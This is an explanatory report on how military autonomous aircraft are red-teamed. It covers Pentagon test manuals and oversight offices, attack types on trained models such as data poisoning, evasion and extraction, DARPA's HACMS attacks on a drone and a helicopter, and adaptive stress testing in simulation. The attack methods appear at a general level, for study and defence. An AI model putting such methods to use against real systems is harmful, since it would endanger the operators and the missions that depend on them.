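In a cooperative assessment, testers look for vulnerabilities with the developer's help. They may have design documents, user accounts and engineers on hand to answer questions, because the aim is to find as many flaws as possible in the time available. On the patrol aircraft, testers might start at the maintenance computer and find within a day that the jets accept an altered mission file. They would then know that the flaw exists, but not whether an enemy could reach the computer.

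Under the Department of War manual, government teams are to use both known and newly discovered flaws to try to disrupt functions critical to the mission or safety. Testers should get direct access to the real aircraft when possible, but should use a cyber range, an isolated network built for such tests, when an attack might be unsafe or destroy something valuable. Programme managers must budget for equipment that testers can ruin or restore.

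Before testing begins, the owner and the testers agree on rules of engagement, including lists of what the team may and may not attack. An owner could use those lists to protect an embarrassing component, so the manual forbids leaving a component out of the plan, or rewriting the plan, on the grounds that everyone knows the component will fail. Testers must record and explain every departure from the plan. These rules may be the most useful in the manual for anyone who worries that red teaming is done for show, provided somebody outside the programme office reads the reports.

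For aircraft, much of this work takes place at the Air Force Test Center, which runs the test wings at Edwards Air Force Base in California and Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The Air Dominance Combined Test Force at Edwards takes part in CCA flight testing. Its members are military personnel, government civilians and contractors, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. At an Air & Space Forces Association panel in February 2026, Lieutenant Colonel Jensen described the work there as "heavy vendor-led" developmental testing, with his unit working alongside the vendors.

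This arrangement is sensible for finding faults because the people who can fix the software are present, but it is less independent than a separate government test. The Test Center, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Life Cycle Management Center, which manages the purchase, also belong to the same command, Air Force Materiel Command.

### What a certified red team is

Developmental tests can include hostile tactics too. Testers call the combination of hostile tactics and cooperative work purple teaming, because it mixes red and blue. Under the Department of War manual, testers should use even the hostile tactics collaboratively, because test time is short. If the red team spends two days stuck outside a network, the blue team might let it in so that the other tests can go ahead. This saves time but makes the test a less realistic rehearsal for war.

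Testing on a closed range requires neither a certified red team nor a security permit. When an attack takes place on the Pentagon's own networks, the National Security Agency must have certified the team, according to the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), manual 5000.99.

The distinction makes sense because a careless attack on a live network could damage systems that people are using, rather than just a closed test range. It also means that readers can learn little about who did the attacking from a report of a "cyber test". The military services set the qualifications for their developmental testers, and the 2026 manual notes that cyber test teams can be scarce and in high demand.

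Certification also doesn't reliably show whether a team can attack a trained model, because breaking into a network takes very different skills from finding markings that make a camera misidentify an aircraft. Under the cyber manual, working groups bring in AI experts "as appropriate", and DARPA has begun building a separate red team for military AI.

### Adversarial assessments

In an adversarial assessment, a red team acts as a realistic enemy while a military unit tries to carry out its mission, and testers measure the effect. The service's operational test agency is in charge. The Air Force's agency is the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which reports to the service's chief of staff, not to the officials buying the aircraft.

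According to the Department of Defense's survivability manual, the agency should test with aircraft like those that units will receive, and with trained operators and cyber defenders. The red team represents the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. The test should also include jamming, and programme managers have to arrange for specially certified teams to handle the radio spectrum.

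In the adversarial assessment, testers evaluate how well the unit prevents an attack, limits the damage and recovers. On the patrol, the red team might begin outside the base network. If it reached the maintenance computer and moved the patrol box, the testers would time how long the ground crew took to notice and check whether an intruder got through the gap this left in the patrol. The cooperative assessment had already shown that the jets accept an altered file, so this one tests whether an altered file would make the mission fail.

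When an attack is too dangerous to carry out on a flying aircraft, testers can use a white card, which tells participants to act as if the attack has succeeded. A white card can show how a crew responds to losing its navigation, but it provides no evidence that an enemy could cause that loss. The 2026 cyber manual requires test reports to record the use of white cards. Readers can check this record to avoid mistaking simulated attacks for real break-ins.

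Adversarial tests may also happen less often. In the survivability manual's table of activities, programmes repeat cooperative testing for each acquisition decision, but whether they repeat adversarial testing depends on their purchasing route. A fast programme could therefore test its aircraft cooperatively several times but against a realistic enemy only once.

### Who can stop an aircraft

None of the attackers can stop an aircraft from entering service. They report what they found, and other people decide whether it matters.

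The authorising official decides whether a system is secure enough to connect to military networks and operate. The Department of War manual requires cyber testing before each of these decisions, and the programme manager must provide all current results. The official can refuse permission or grant it with conditions. The decision authority, a senior purchasing official, approves a programme's move from one phase to the next. For the largest programmes, this may be the Pentagon's acquisition chief. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the cyber test plans of some of the largest programmes and advises on others, but this approval is not a judgement of the test results.

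The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has the strongest claim to independence. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the services to evaluate their own weapons, and the Director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. For programmes on the office's oversight list, the Director approves test strategies and plans for operational and live-fire testing. The Department of Defense manual requires test organisations to submit the plans at least 30 days before a test begins. The Director can therefore refuse a plan that omits the red team or gives it too little time.

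The Director has no veto over fielding. By law, a major weapon programme can't go beyond low-rate production until it has completed its initial operational testing and the Director has reported on it, but aircraft from the earlier batches can enter service before then. The Marine Corps declared its first F-35 squadron ready for combat in 2015, but the Pentagon didn't approve full-rate production until March 2024, by which time Lockheed Martin had built about a thousand of the jets.

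The Air Force could do something similar with CCA, since its contracts already cover production as well as development. If an adversarial assessment in 2029 found serious flaws, the Air Force would probably change the software and might slow later orders. It would be unlikely to ground aircraft already delivered unless the authorising official or a commander was alarmed enough to order it.

### The cuts of 2025

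In late May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. He put Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, in charge. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless.

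The overlap between the services' own test agencies and the Director's office is partly deliberate. A service's test agency answers to the chief of that service, who may badly want the aircraft, while the Director does not answer to that chief. The argument about duplication still has some merit, as developers complain about answering the same questions for several offices.

The order left the office's legal duties in place, but each test plan can now get less attention. The 2026 cyber manual, written nine months later by a different part of the Pentagon, still has the Director coordinating cyber test policy and states that developmental cyber testing does not replace operational testing. The oversight list had recently held more than 200 programmes, which would give each of the 46 remaining people more than four. The office can read the plans less closely or drop programmes from the list,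 and either would make it easier for a weak red-team exercise to pass.

### Enemies that adapt

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires realistic testing to ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive enemy changes tactics after seeing what the aircraft does, so a target drone that flies the same scripted path in every trial does not meet that description. After software changes, testers must also look for new operating states in the weapon and test those.

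The directive does not specify how much time the enemy should have to adapt or how skilled it should be. A red team that gets one afternoon to watch the jets and another to try a countermeasure has arguably adapted, but a foreign air force would have years to do so.

The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than people often describe. One Air Force officer, for example, cited it as requiring humans to stay in control of lethal decisions, according to Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft From Concept to Combat Readiness* (2026). Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but those that engage only targets a human has selected are exempt. The Air Force says a human will always decide whether to release a CCA's weapons, so the aircraft may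 well be exempt, though the testing requirement would still apply.

### Tests for trained models

In December 2024, the Department of Defense issued more specific rules in manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual has only two sentences of instructions on survivability testing. One requires tests to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". The other directs testers to consider how the data, the model and the sensors give an enemy more to attack.

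Data poisoning means tampering with the data that developers use to train or check a model. An enemy with access to a supplier's image collection could add pictures that teach the model to ignore one type of aircraft. Evasion means deceiving the finished model, for instance with markings that make it mistake an intruder for an airliner. Interrogation means sending a system questions or inputs to get information from it. For example, someone could send several aircraft to different distances from the jets to learn how close one can come before they react.

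In computer security, extraction usually means copying a model, or recovering its training data, by studying the model's answers. The manual's glossary defines it more broadly, as retrieving information or features from data "using AI techniques". A tester could satisfy that definition with ordinary data analysis, without attacking anything. The 2026 cyber manual is clearer because it refers specifically to model extraction attacks.

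Under the Department of Defense's AI manual, programme managers must ensure that testers can see the training data and the model's technical specifications, and contracts should cover the trained models themselves. Testers also keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, because a company could otherwise tune its model to the test, even unintentionally. According to the manual, training twice on the same data can produce two different models. An evasion attack that failed on one version may therefore work on the next, even if the developers changed nothing they thought important.

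The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office supports this work by issuing guidance on testing AI, setting policy on how to write testable requirements and helping develop common tools. Neither manual assigns it to attack a particular aircraft or gives it authority to stop one. By 2026 it reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees developmental testing.

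### The gap around reinforcement learning

The AI manual does not apply to generative AI, "other advanced types" or reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that can teach an aircraft to manoeuvre. The Department of Defense focused on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test methods were most mature there. It promised to update the manual once test methods for the other types had matured.

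There is a reasonable technical reason for the exclusion. Much of the manual concerns datasets, including the hidden set that developers never see. This works for a model that labels pictures, because testers can withhold some pictures from the developer. An agent trained by reinforcement learning produces its own experience by acting in a simulator, so there may be no fixed set of examples to withhold. The closest equivalent would be a group of opponents, with their own tactics, that the developer had never practised against. Testers could build such a group, but the manual doesn't require it.

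Because of the exclusion, the manual covers only part of the patrol aircraft's software. It covers the model that identifies intruders, which learned from labelled pictures, so somebody must try to fool that model. The decoy trick exploits the jets' habit of turning together toward the nearest contact. They would have learned this habit by reinforcement learning, so the manual doesn't require anyone to look for the trick. The manual does require the AI to be evaluated together with the rest of the aircraft, so testers would presumably see the jets manoeuvre. But they could watch a hundred planned scenarios without searching for one that defeats the jets.

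Directive 3000.09 still applies, because it has no exception for how a weapon was trained, and the adaptive enemy it describes could well discover the decoy trick. The survivability manual also applies, and covers cyberattack, electronic warfare and AI-based threats for any weapon. The Department of War's cyber manual, issued fourteen months after the AI manual, lists machine learning, deep learning and robotics among the things to examine and makes no exception for reinforcement learning. It closes part of the gap, since a working group must consider whether someone could poison the training of a learned manoeuvre or steal the agent that performs it. But it does not require a trained opponent that searches for bad habits. Exploiting those habits takes no access to the computers, so this kind of attack fits awkwardly in a manual on cyber testing.

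A programme can do more than the manuals require, but testing competes for money and time, and tests that no rule requires are easy to cut.

The gap matters because such software is already flying. Aerospace America reports that a test team at Eglin used agents "ranging from scripted heuristics to deep reinforcement learning" to fly XQ-58 jets in one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range. Major Trent McMullen, whose division ran the tests, said that even the learned agents had to ask permission before taking a simulated shot. Shield AI, one of the candidates to supply CCA mission software, used reinforcement learning "where appropriate" in its agents for an experimental fighter, according to its *Autonomy for the World*. Neither account shows that a production CCA will use software that learned its manoeuvres through reinforcement learning. If it does, the permission rule will limit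 what the aircraft can shoot at but won't stop a decoy from leading it away.

### How Britain divides the work

British rules put more weight on responsibility within each organisation. The Ministry of Defence published its main directive on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and the ministry's principles require AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure".

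Britain has no direct counterpart to the American Director, who must by law approve operational test plans and report to the legislature. The National Audit Office reports to Parliament on defence spending but does not approve a red team's plans. Flight safety has a stronger independent check. The Military Aviation Authority, set up in 2010 after an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan, regulates military airworthiness independently of the people who buy and fly the aircraft. Its rules cover cyber threats to airworthiness.

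A British regulator could object to an aircraft that an intruder can crash. An aircraft that patrols safely but in the wrong place would still be airworthy, so the organisation that wants to use it would be mainly responsible for judging it. The American system has an official who is better placed to raise that problem, at least while the official has enough staff.

### Who attacked Skyborg and CCA

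The rules describe who should attack an aircraft. Officials have been much less forthcoming about who has attacked these ones.

Skyborg was the Air Force's earlier effort to build software for uncrewed jets that fly with fighters, and CCA grew partly out of it. The Air Force Research Laboratory and the Life Cycle Management Center shared the work, according to the laboratory's *Skyborg*. The test wing at Eglin carried out the first test flights, which checked that the software could navigate, stay inside a set area and keep within the aircraft's limits, the laboratory reported. These were sensible first steps, but nobody in that account was trying to make the software fail.

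Officials have not publicly named any team that attacked Skyborg. The closest they came was to describe a research programme. In June 2020 Will Roper, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, said that a joint project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was looking for vulnerabilities in AI and ways to harden it. The Air Force was paying $15 million a year for this. Roper said the scientists had fooled some of the world's best algorithms into labelling an airliner as a pig. Reim reported the remarks in an article about Skyborg, but the article doesn't say that the scientists attacked Skyborg.

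Outsiders also cannot tell whether anyone has red-teamed CCA's mission autonomy. Certified red teams or government testers may well have attacked it, and the Pentagon would have good reasons to keep their findings secret. But naming the office that did the work, and how long it had, would tell an enemy very little.

The Experimental Operations Unit, the tactics unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, is the most visible group working with the aircraft, but it is not a red team. Jensen, its commander, told the Air & Space Forces Association panel that his staff treat the software much like a student pilot, starting with whether it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft, then adding harder tasks. They deal with the software companies almost daily. A neighbouring unit, the 422nd Test and Evaluation Squadron, handles the operational side of demonstrations with crewed fighters. Both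 units will find plenty of weaknesses, but they are trying to help the software succeed.

Air Force exercises are becoming more realistic. One at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada took Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) beyond the usual flight-test setting to test operations from dispersed sites, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. Realistic conditions can expose problems that don't appear on a test range. But an exercise is an adversarial assessment only if someone in it is free to attack the aircraft and testers measure the effect on the mission.

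Adversary-air squadrons could play the attacker. Their pilots already fly as the enemy in training, and two of the squadrons are based at Nellis. They would be well suited to finding a habit like the joint turn, because experienced pilots look for patterns in an opponent's flying. Much of the public discussion so far has instead been about uncrewed jets playing the enemy against crewed fighters. Trimble's *Pentagon And Industry Revive Red Air Role For CCA* describes proposals of this kind. These exercises would be useful training for the pilots, and could also give the jets' developers some of the adversarial testing they need, if the pilots were allowed to exploit the software's mistakes and someone recorded them.

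The speed of software updates will make all of these roles harder. Jensen's ideal is for his unit to fly, tell the supplier what it disliked and have a corrected version by the next morning, though he thought this might be some way off. The Department of War manual requires testers to assess new risks from recurring software releases and to check that repairs have not introduced new vulnerabilities. Testers can rerun automated tests overnight, but a red team that needs six weeks to learn how the jets behave would fall about 40 versions behind if updates came daily.

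## Controlled attacks on a drone and an uncrewed helicopter

Officials have said almost nothing about attacks on the CCA but have published a good deal about attacks on two older uncrewed aircraft. In DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017, a red team broke into a small quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter. Engineers then rebuilt much of the software using formal methods, and the same red team attacked again. The attackers, the builders and DARPA have each described what happened, and their accounts differ on important points.

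### Two aircraft and a well-informed attacker

The quadcopter was a hobby model with open-source software. The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which is nearly ten metres long, weighs about two tonnes and can fly itself, though it usually carries a safety pilot. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, which all of them could examine, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the proprietary helicopter. The programme also covered ground vehicles, including cars. Researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, who built the operating system's core, worked on four of the programme's hardware platforms, two of them aircraft, according to CSIRO's *Starting 2017 off strong*.

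The avionics company Rockwell Collins led the blue team for the aircraft. Draper, a non-profit engineering laboratory, led the red team, and the security company Assured Information Security did most of the hands-on attacking.

The threat model assumed that attackers knew everything about the design, including the source code, but could not touch the aircraft. The programme concentrated on remote attacks because an enemy could use one against many vehicles at once, and it assumed that the hardware worked correctly. According to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, the blue team did not have to keep the radio link working against jamming or stop an attacker who had stolen an authorised operator's identity. The team also treated every order from a legitimate operator as valid, even an order to crash. Its main job was therefore to make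 the aircraft obey properly formed orders from the right ground station and ignore everything else.

### The first takeover

The red team began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, cut off the operator and took over flying it. Fisher and colleagues were not surprised, because the manufacturer had probably worried more about owners losing control of the aircraft than about hijacking.

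The red team also broke into the helicopter. Its designers had concentrated on safety, and by 2013 the team could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Cofer and colleagues report that the break-in took less than an hour and exploited configuration and memory faults in components from other companies. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

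This round makes the later ones easier to interpret, because the team had shown that it could break into both aircraft.

### Locked out, then let in

The programme had three phases of 18 months, each ending with another attack. In the first phase, the blue team rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The new version kept nearly all the old functions, including about 80% of the ability to follow a route by satellite navigation. The red team again had the source code and six weeks, but could not break in by radio.

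For the second phase, the blue team added camera software running on ordinary Linux and deliberately left it unverified. Real programmes can rarely replace all their old code, so the researchers wanted to know whether the rebuilt parts could stay secure alongside weak software. The red team spent another six weeks on the quadcopter and the helicopter and again failed to break in from outside. It also received administrator rights inside the Linux partition, the isolated section of the computer that ran the camera software, and could run any program there. In one test, it attacked from inside the quadcopter in flight. Fisher and colleagues report that the attack destroyed the camera application but did not affect the flight.

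Giving the red team this access saved time. Linux has so many known weaknesses that a determined enemy would probably get in eventually, so it was more useful to learn what the enemy could do next.

### The attack in flight

According to DARPA, the red team tried to hack the Little Bird in the final test with two test pilots on board, and the programme was so confident that it was "willing to risk the lives of those two pilots". The builders' final report, Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), describes a less dramatic test.

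On 9 February 2017 the helicopter took off from Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, for a test against two attacks the team had prepared. The report mentions one safety pilot, who could override the autonomous system but whose presence still showed confidence in the software. But the flight demonstrated how the helicopter handled two known attacks, rather than repeating the open-ended search for weaknesses.

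The red team had built a corrupted maintenance device for the first attack. Its malware was meant to spread from the data recorder and stow the surveillance camera, which would have ended the mission. The attack worked on the original helicopter, but on the rebuilt one the malware could not leave the recorder's partition.

For the second attack, Boeing's engineers altered the camera software to imitate a part that a supplier had corrupted. The Little Bird has a mode in which it circles the point where the camera is aimed. The altered software gave a false point on a mountain outside the permitted area. The defence was a geofence, software that compares the aircraft's position and speed with a boundary and makes the aircraft loiter if it is about to cross. Cofer and colleagues report that both attacks failed.

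The team left one rebuilt component out of the flight. This component determined whether the helicopter was on the ground, and an error could make the aircraft lose control. The engineers judged an attack on it too risky even with a pilot aboard, so they tested it in a simulator.

### Why the camera software stayed in its partition

The defence started with the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what each program can reach. The mission computers on both aircraft used seL4, a small kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers had proved that the code does what its specification says, and that a program can never gain more access than its permissions allow or change another program's data without permission. In seL4 a permission works like a key to one object, such as a block of memory, and a program cannot use the object without the key.

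Boeing's engineers then divided the mission computer into partitions, separating the camera and the data recorder from the software that handled navigation and orders, and rewrote the critical parts. These changes improved security. Klein and colleagues point out that moving old software into a single partition adds no security by itself, because an intruder still gets access to everything inside it.

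Attackers often exploit mistakes in a parser, the code that turns raw incoming data into something a program can use. The blue team wrote the critical code in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. The team also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid authentication. On the helicopter, another component checked each ground station's authority, so that a station cleared only to steer the camera could not change the route.

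Finally, the engineers wrote a formal description of the components and the connections allowed between them. Software tools checked properties of this design and generated both the kernel's list of permissions and the code that joined the components. Klein and colleagues describe proofs that the generated permissions match the connections in the design. If the design has no connection between the camera and the flight computer, the finished system should not have one either.

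The proof was incomplete. The last step, from these results to the security of the whole aircraft, was an informal argument. Most of the tool that assembled the system had no proof, and neither did the commercial operating system on the helicopter's flight computer. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

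The helicopter's mission computer had an Intel processor, but the full set of kernel proofs that Klein and colleagues describe applied to a type of ARM processor. DARPA's statement that the red team was "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the helicopter's camera partition therefore seems too strong. The partition held, but part of the evidence for it came from the attack rather than the proofs.

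### From the camera to the flight computer

In an April 2017 demonstration with the quadcopter, the attacker got into the camera's Linux system through its unsecured Wi-Fi connection, as the organisers intended, and then tried to take over the aircraft.

The attacker needed to send orders to the flight computer, which controls the motors. The camera partition had no connection to the internal data link that carries those orders. All orders had to pass through a component that used secret keys to check that they came from the ground station. The attacker's best plan was to replace those keys.

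This plan worked on a version of the software with a known flaw. The attacker reached memory outside the camera partition, replaced the keys, locked out the real operator and landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". On the secure version, the attacker found only blank memory, then tried to overload the processor. This crashed the camera's copy of Linux and cut off the attacker, but the quadcopter kept flying. According to Rockwell Collins, the operator restarted the camera software by radio within seconds.

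| Route out of the camera partition | What blocks it | What the defence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Change the secret keys in memory | The kernel's memory permissions | The kernel proof applying to this processor, and sound hardware |
| Send orders straight to the flight computer | The absence of any connection | The finished system matching the design |
| Forge an order from the ground station | Authentication | The keys staying secret |
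| Overload the processor | The kernel's limits on each partition's computing time | Correct settings for those limits |
| Send false camera data through a permitted connection | The geofence, if the aircraft would leave its area | The boundary and the rules for enforcing it being right |

The last route matters most for a CCA. In the attack with the false point on the mountain, the partitions worked correctly but would not have saved the mission, because the helicopter was supposed to accept points from its camera. The geofence kept the aircraft inside the area, but a false point within the boundary would not have triggered an alarm.

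The two jets whose patrol box moved forty kilometres have a similar weakness. Software built this way would reject an altered mission file that lacked valid authentication. But if an attacker controlled a maintenance computer authorised to approve such files, the jets would accept the new box and patrol the wrong area. Similarly, a trained model that misclassified an intruding aircraft as an airliner would send the wrong classification through an approved connection. HACMS tested whether one piece of software could interfere with another, not whether the aircraft made good decisions.

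### "Yet to be successfully hacked"

DARPA states that "to this day, the system has yet to be successfully hacked". A narrow version of this claim is well supported. Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. They also quote the red team's final report, in which the team said it found no memory corruption or isolation failures in the verified components it assessed.

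DARPA also let attendees at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, attack the quadcopter on 6 August 2021. The organisers had disabled its ability to fly. Nobody took it over, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, though hackers could break into the camera software. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of the kernel's developers, wrote on the kernel's mailing list that it had "defeated the hackers comprehensively".

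The DEF CON challenge is weaker evidence than the earlier rounds. DEF CON attracts very capable people, but the magazine doesn't report how many tried or for how long, and few would have prepared as thoroughly as a team with six weeks and the designers' help. The challenge did bring in attackers with different habits, which the programme had lacked.

The red team's own account, Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is harder to reconcile with DARPA's statement. It praises the "unprecedented level of security" of the final systems but says that vulnerabilities remained. The red team got an aircraft to violate its geofence. It also made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the software had a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down. Draper attributes both failures to specifications that did not capture what people wanted.

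The final systems had weaknesses in their communications too, which is unsurprising because the programme had decided early on not to cover much of that area. Draper also warns that people who were not experts in the tools could believe they had stronger guarantees than they did. Earlier assessments had found many other vulnerabilities, which the blue teams removed before the final delivery.

Whether DARPA's statement is true depends on what counts as hacking. Nobody is known to have escaped from a partition or taken control of a rebuilt aircraft. But a geofence is meant to keep an aircraft inside an area, so an attacker who gets the aircraft out has defeated the geofence. It would be more accurate to say that the isolation between partitions has survived every published attack.

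### How far the comparison goes

The before-and-after design gives much better evidence than a single report that found no flaws, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had almost no security. Ordinary engineers could have added authentication without proving anything, and that might have been enough to stop the first takeover. The programme had no third aircraft, rebuilt by a good team using conventional methods, for comparison.

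The test in which the red team had a foothold is better evidence for the formal approach, because the team was already past the authentication. Attackers regularly get through the separation between programs in conventional systems, so it is unusual that the verified kernel withstood six weeks of attacks by people who had its source code.

Fisher reports in *DARPA’s HACMS Program* that the attackers took part in design meetings. They therefore understood the aircraft far better than most enemies would. But the blue team also learned what these particular attackers looked for and fixed what they found, so by the third phase the aircraft were well prepared for this red team but perhaps less prepared for a different one.

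Two aircraft in one programme are also a small sample. Both used the same kernel and similar designs, so their results were not really independent. The Little Bird's original mission software had about 87,000 lines of code, and a modern combat aircraft has far more software and many more suppliers.

### Proof or attack?

Supporters of formal methods see red teaming as part of an endless cycle in which attackers find a flaw, engineers patch it, and the attackers find another. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, including flaws nobody has thought of. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* says that "nothing works better" for protecting software. Ray Richards, who managed HACMS in its later years, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that testing becomes slower and less effective as software grows more complex.

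Proofs may also suit frequently updated software better than red teaming does. A computer can rerun a proof after each change and identify the parts that no longer hold, although somebody then has to repair those parts.

The proof itself may contain a mistake. *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (Computing Research Association, 2018) addresses this problem with the proof assistant, a general tool for stating and checking proofs about many kinds of software. Many security tools enforce a simple rule with complicated code, so a bug in that code can defeat the rule. The part of a proof assistant that checks proofs can be small, so people can examine it much more thoroughly than they could examine every security product.

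A valid proof can still rest on a false assumption. CompCert, for example, is a compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly. The computer scientist John Regehr and his colleagues tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. About six processor-years of testing found no wrong translations in the proved part. Fisher and colleagues tell this story partly as a warning, but it shows the value of both proof and testing.

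Red teams can uncover assumptions that an aircraft's developers have missed, which Klein and colleagues say was part of the purpose of the attack from the camera partition. Some assumptions are physical, since the kernel's proofs do not cover attacks that exploit faults in memory chips or infer secrets from how long operations take. Others concern the specification, as the geofence violation shows. A proof can establish that code follows its rules for enforcing a boundary, but someone has to notice that those rules allow the aircraft to cross it.

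The two methods also overlapped. Draper built tools that searched mathematical models of the blue team's software for flaws. One tool could find a replay attack, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again later. People had already found this attack by hand, so finding it again only tested the tool, but such a program can repeat the search whenever the software changes.

The seL4 team spent about two person-years designing and writing the kernel and eleven proving it correct. At the same rate, proving the Little Bird's original mission software would have taken almost 100 person-years. That estimate is probably too high because kernels are unusually hard to verify, but it shows why the engineers proved a small core and isolated the rest of the software.

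### The tools in 2025 and 2026

Soon after HACMS ended, Congress used a 2018 defence act to require the Pentagon to study its methods. DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. The SafeDocs programme worked on safer parsers, initially for electronic documents. Another programme, PROVERS, is developing tools to help ordinary engineers design software that is easy to prove correct, and to reduce the work of repairing proofs after a change.

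In its paper on cyber resiliency, apparently from April 2025, DARPA says that its tools can secure nearly all existing and future Pentagon systems, that ordinary engineers can afford and use them, and that many have moved to the armed services for further development and use. But DARPA also acknowledges in the paper that some methods still need a high level of expertise and that the tools are less polished than conventional ones. The Pentagon's testing guidebook from the same year is more cautious about the cost.

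The cost figures from seL4 are now a poor guide to current verification costs, because automated proving has improved enormously since then. Cheaper proofs would let engineers verify much more of an aircraft's software, but would not help them decide what the software should do, and Draper traced the geofence violation to a mistake in that decision.

Rockwell Collins and Boeing both took part in HACMS. Rockwell Collins is now part of RTX, whose Collins business is competing to supply the CCA's mission autonomy, and Boeing makes the Ghost Bat. Their involvement does not show that either aircraft uses a verified kernel. The Air Force has not yet chosen the CCA's main software supplier, so it could still ask the competitors to prove that their mission software can reach the flight controls only through approved connections. A red team could then concentrate on harmful orders that those connections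 would let through.

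## Automated search for failures in simulation

The HACMS attackers needed six weeks for each round and mostly looked for ways into the software. Engineers can automate much of the separate search for bad decisions. They run the aircraft's software in a simulator and let a second program control what the software must handle, such as the wind, sensor errors or an enemy aircraft. The second program runs the encounter thousands of times and learns which of its choices cause a failure.

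Researchers automate the search for failures in simulation in two main ways. In adaptive stress testing, a program looks for the most probable chain of events that ends in failure. The other method trains an adversarial policy, an opponent that learns to beat one particular trained agent.

### The most probable way to fail

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for the most probable failure. A simulator can make almost any aircraft collide, for instance by steering another jet into it at the last second, so knowing only that a collision is possible doesn't help a designer much.

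The simulation advances in steps. At each step, the search program picks a disturbance *x*, which can be anything random in the environment, such as a gust or another pilot's turn. Engineers supply a model, *p*(*x* | *s*), of how probable each disturbance is when the simulation is in state *s*. The program then receives a reward *R*:

- *R* = *R*ₑ if the run ends in a failure
- *R* = −*d* if the run ends without one
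- *R* = log *p*(*x* | *s*) at every step before the end

*R*ₑ is a fixed reward for reaching a failure. The miss distance, *d*, measures how close the run came to a failure, so a near miss is penalised less than a wide miss. The logarithm penalises improbable disturbances. The program tries to maximise the total. Because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, a more probable run scores higher. If *R*ₑ is large enough, the program searches first for any failure and then for a more probable one.

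In this hypothetical example, a jet is on patrol and an intruder approaches 600 feet below it. Each run has three ten-second steps. In each step, the intruder flies level with probability 0.90, climbs gently with probability 0.09 or climbs steeply with probability 0.01. The jet's avoidance software copes with an early climb but reacts too late to a steep one in the last ten seconds. With *R*ₑ set to 1,000, *d* in feet and natural logarithms, four of the 27 possible runs score as follows.

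| Intruder's moves | Probability | Result | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, level, level | 0.729 | Misses by 600 feet | −600.3 |
| Steep, level, level | 0.0081 | Misses by 400 feet | −404.8 |
| Level, level, steep | 0.0081 | Near-collision | 995.2 |
| Gentle, gentle, steep | 0.000081 | Near-collision | 990.6 |

An early steep climb and a late one are equally probable, but only the late one causes a failure. A run with two gentle climbs before the steep one also ends in a near-collision, but is a hundred times less probable and scores slightly lower.

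An engineer could try all 27 runs. But Lee and colleagues allowed up to 50 steps, and even three choices at each step would give about 7 × 10²³ runs. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. It records how well each early choice has turned out, uses most of its runs on the promising ones and occasionally tries a less-tested one in case it is better.

The program only has to control the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator, because the same seeds always reproduce the same run. It doesn't need access to the software's internals, so it would suit a test team whose supplier has refused to share the source code. The miss distance is also optional. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives a version for aircraft collisions that applies an infinite penalty to any run that doesn't end in a failure. This version is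 simpler, but the program can't learn from near misses.

### What the search found in ACAS X

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2018 an American standards body accepted it as the replacement for an older system, TCAS. Lee and colleagues had tested prototypes of ACAS X while the US aviation regulator was still developing it. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

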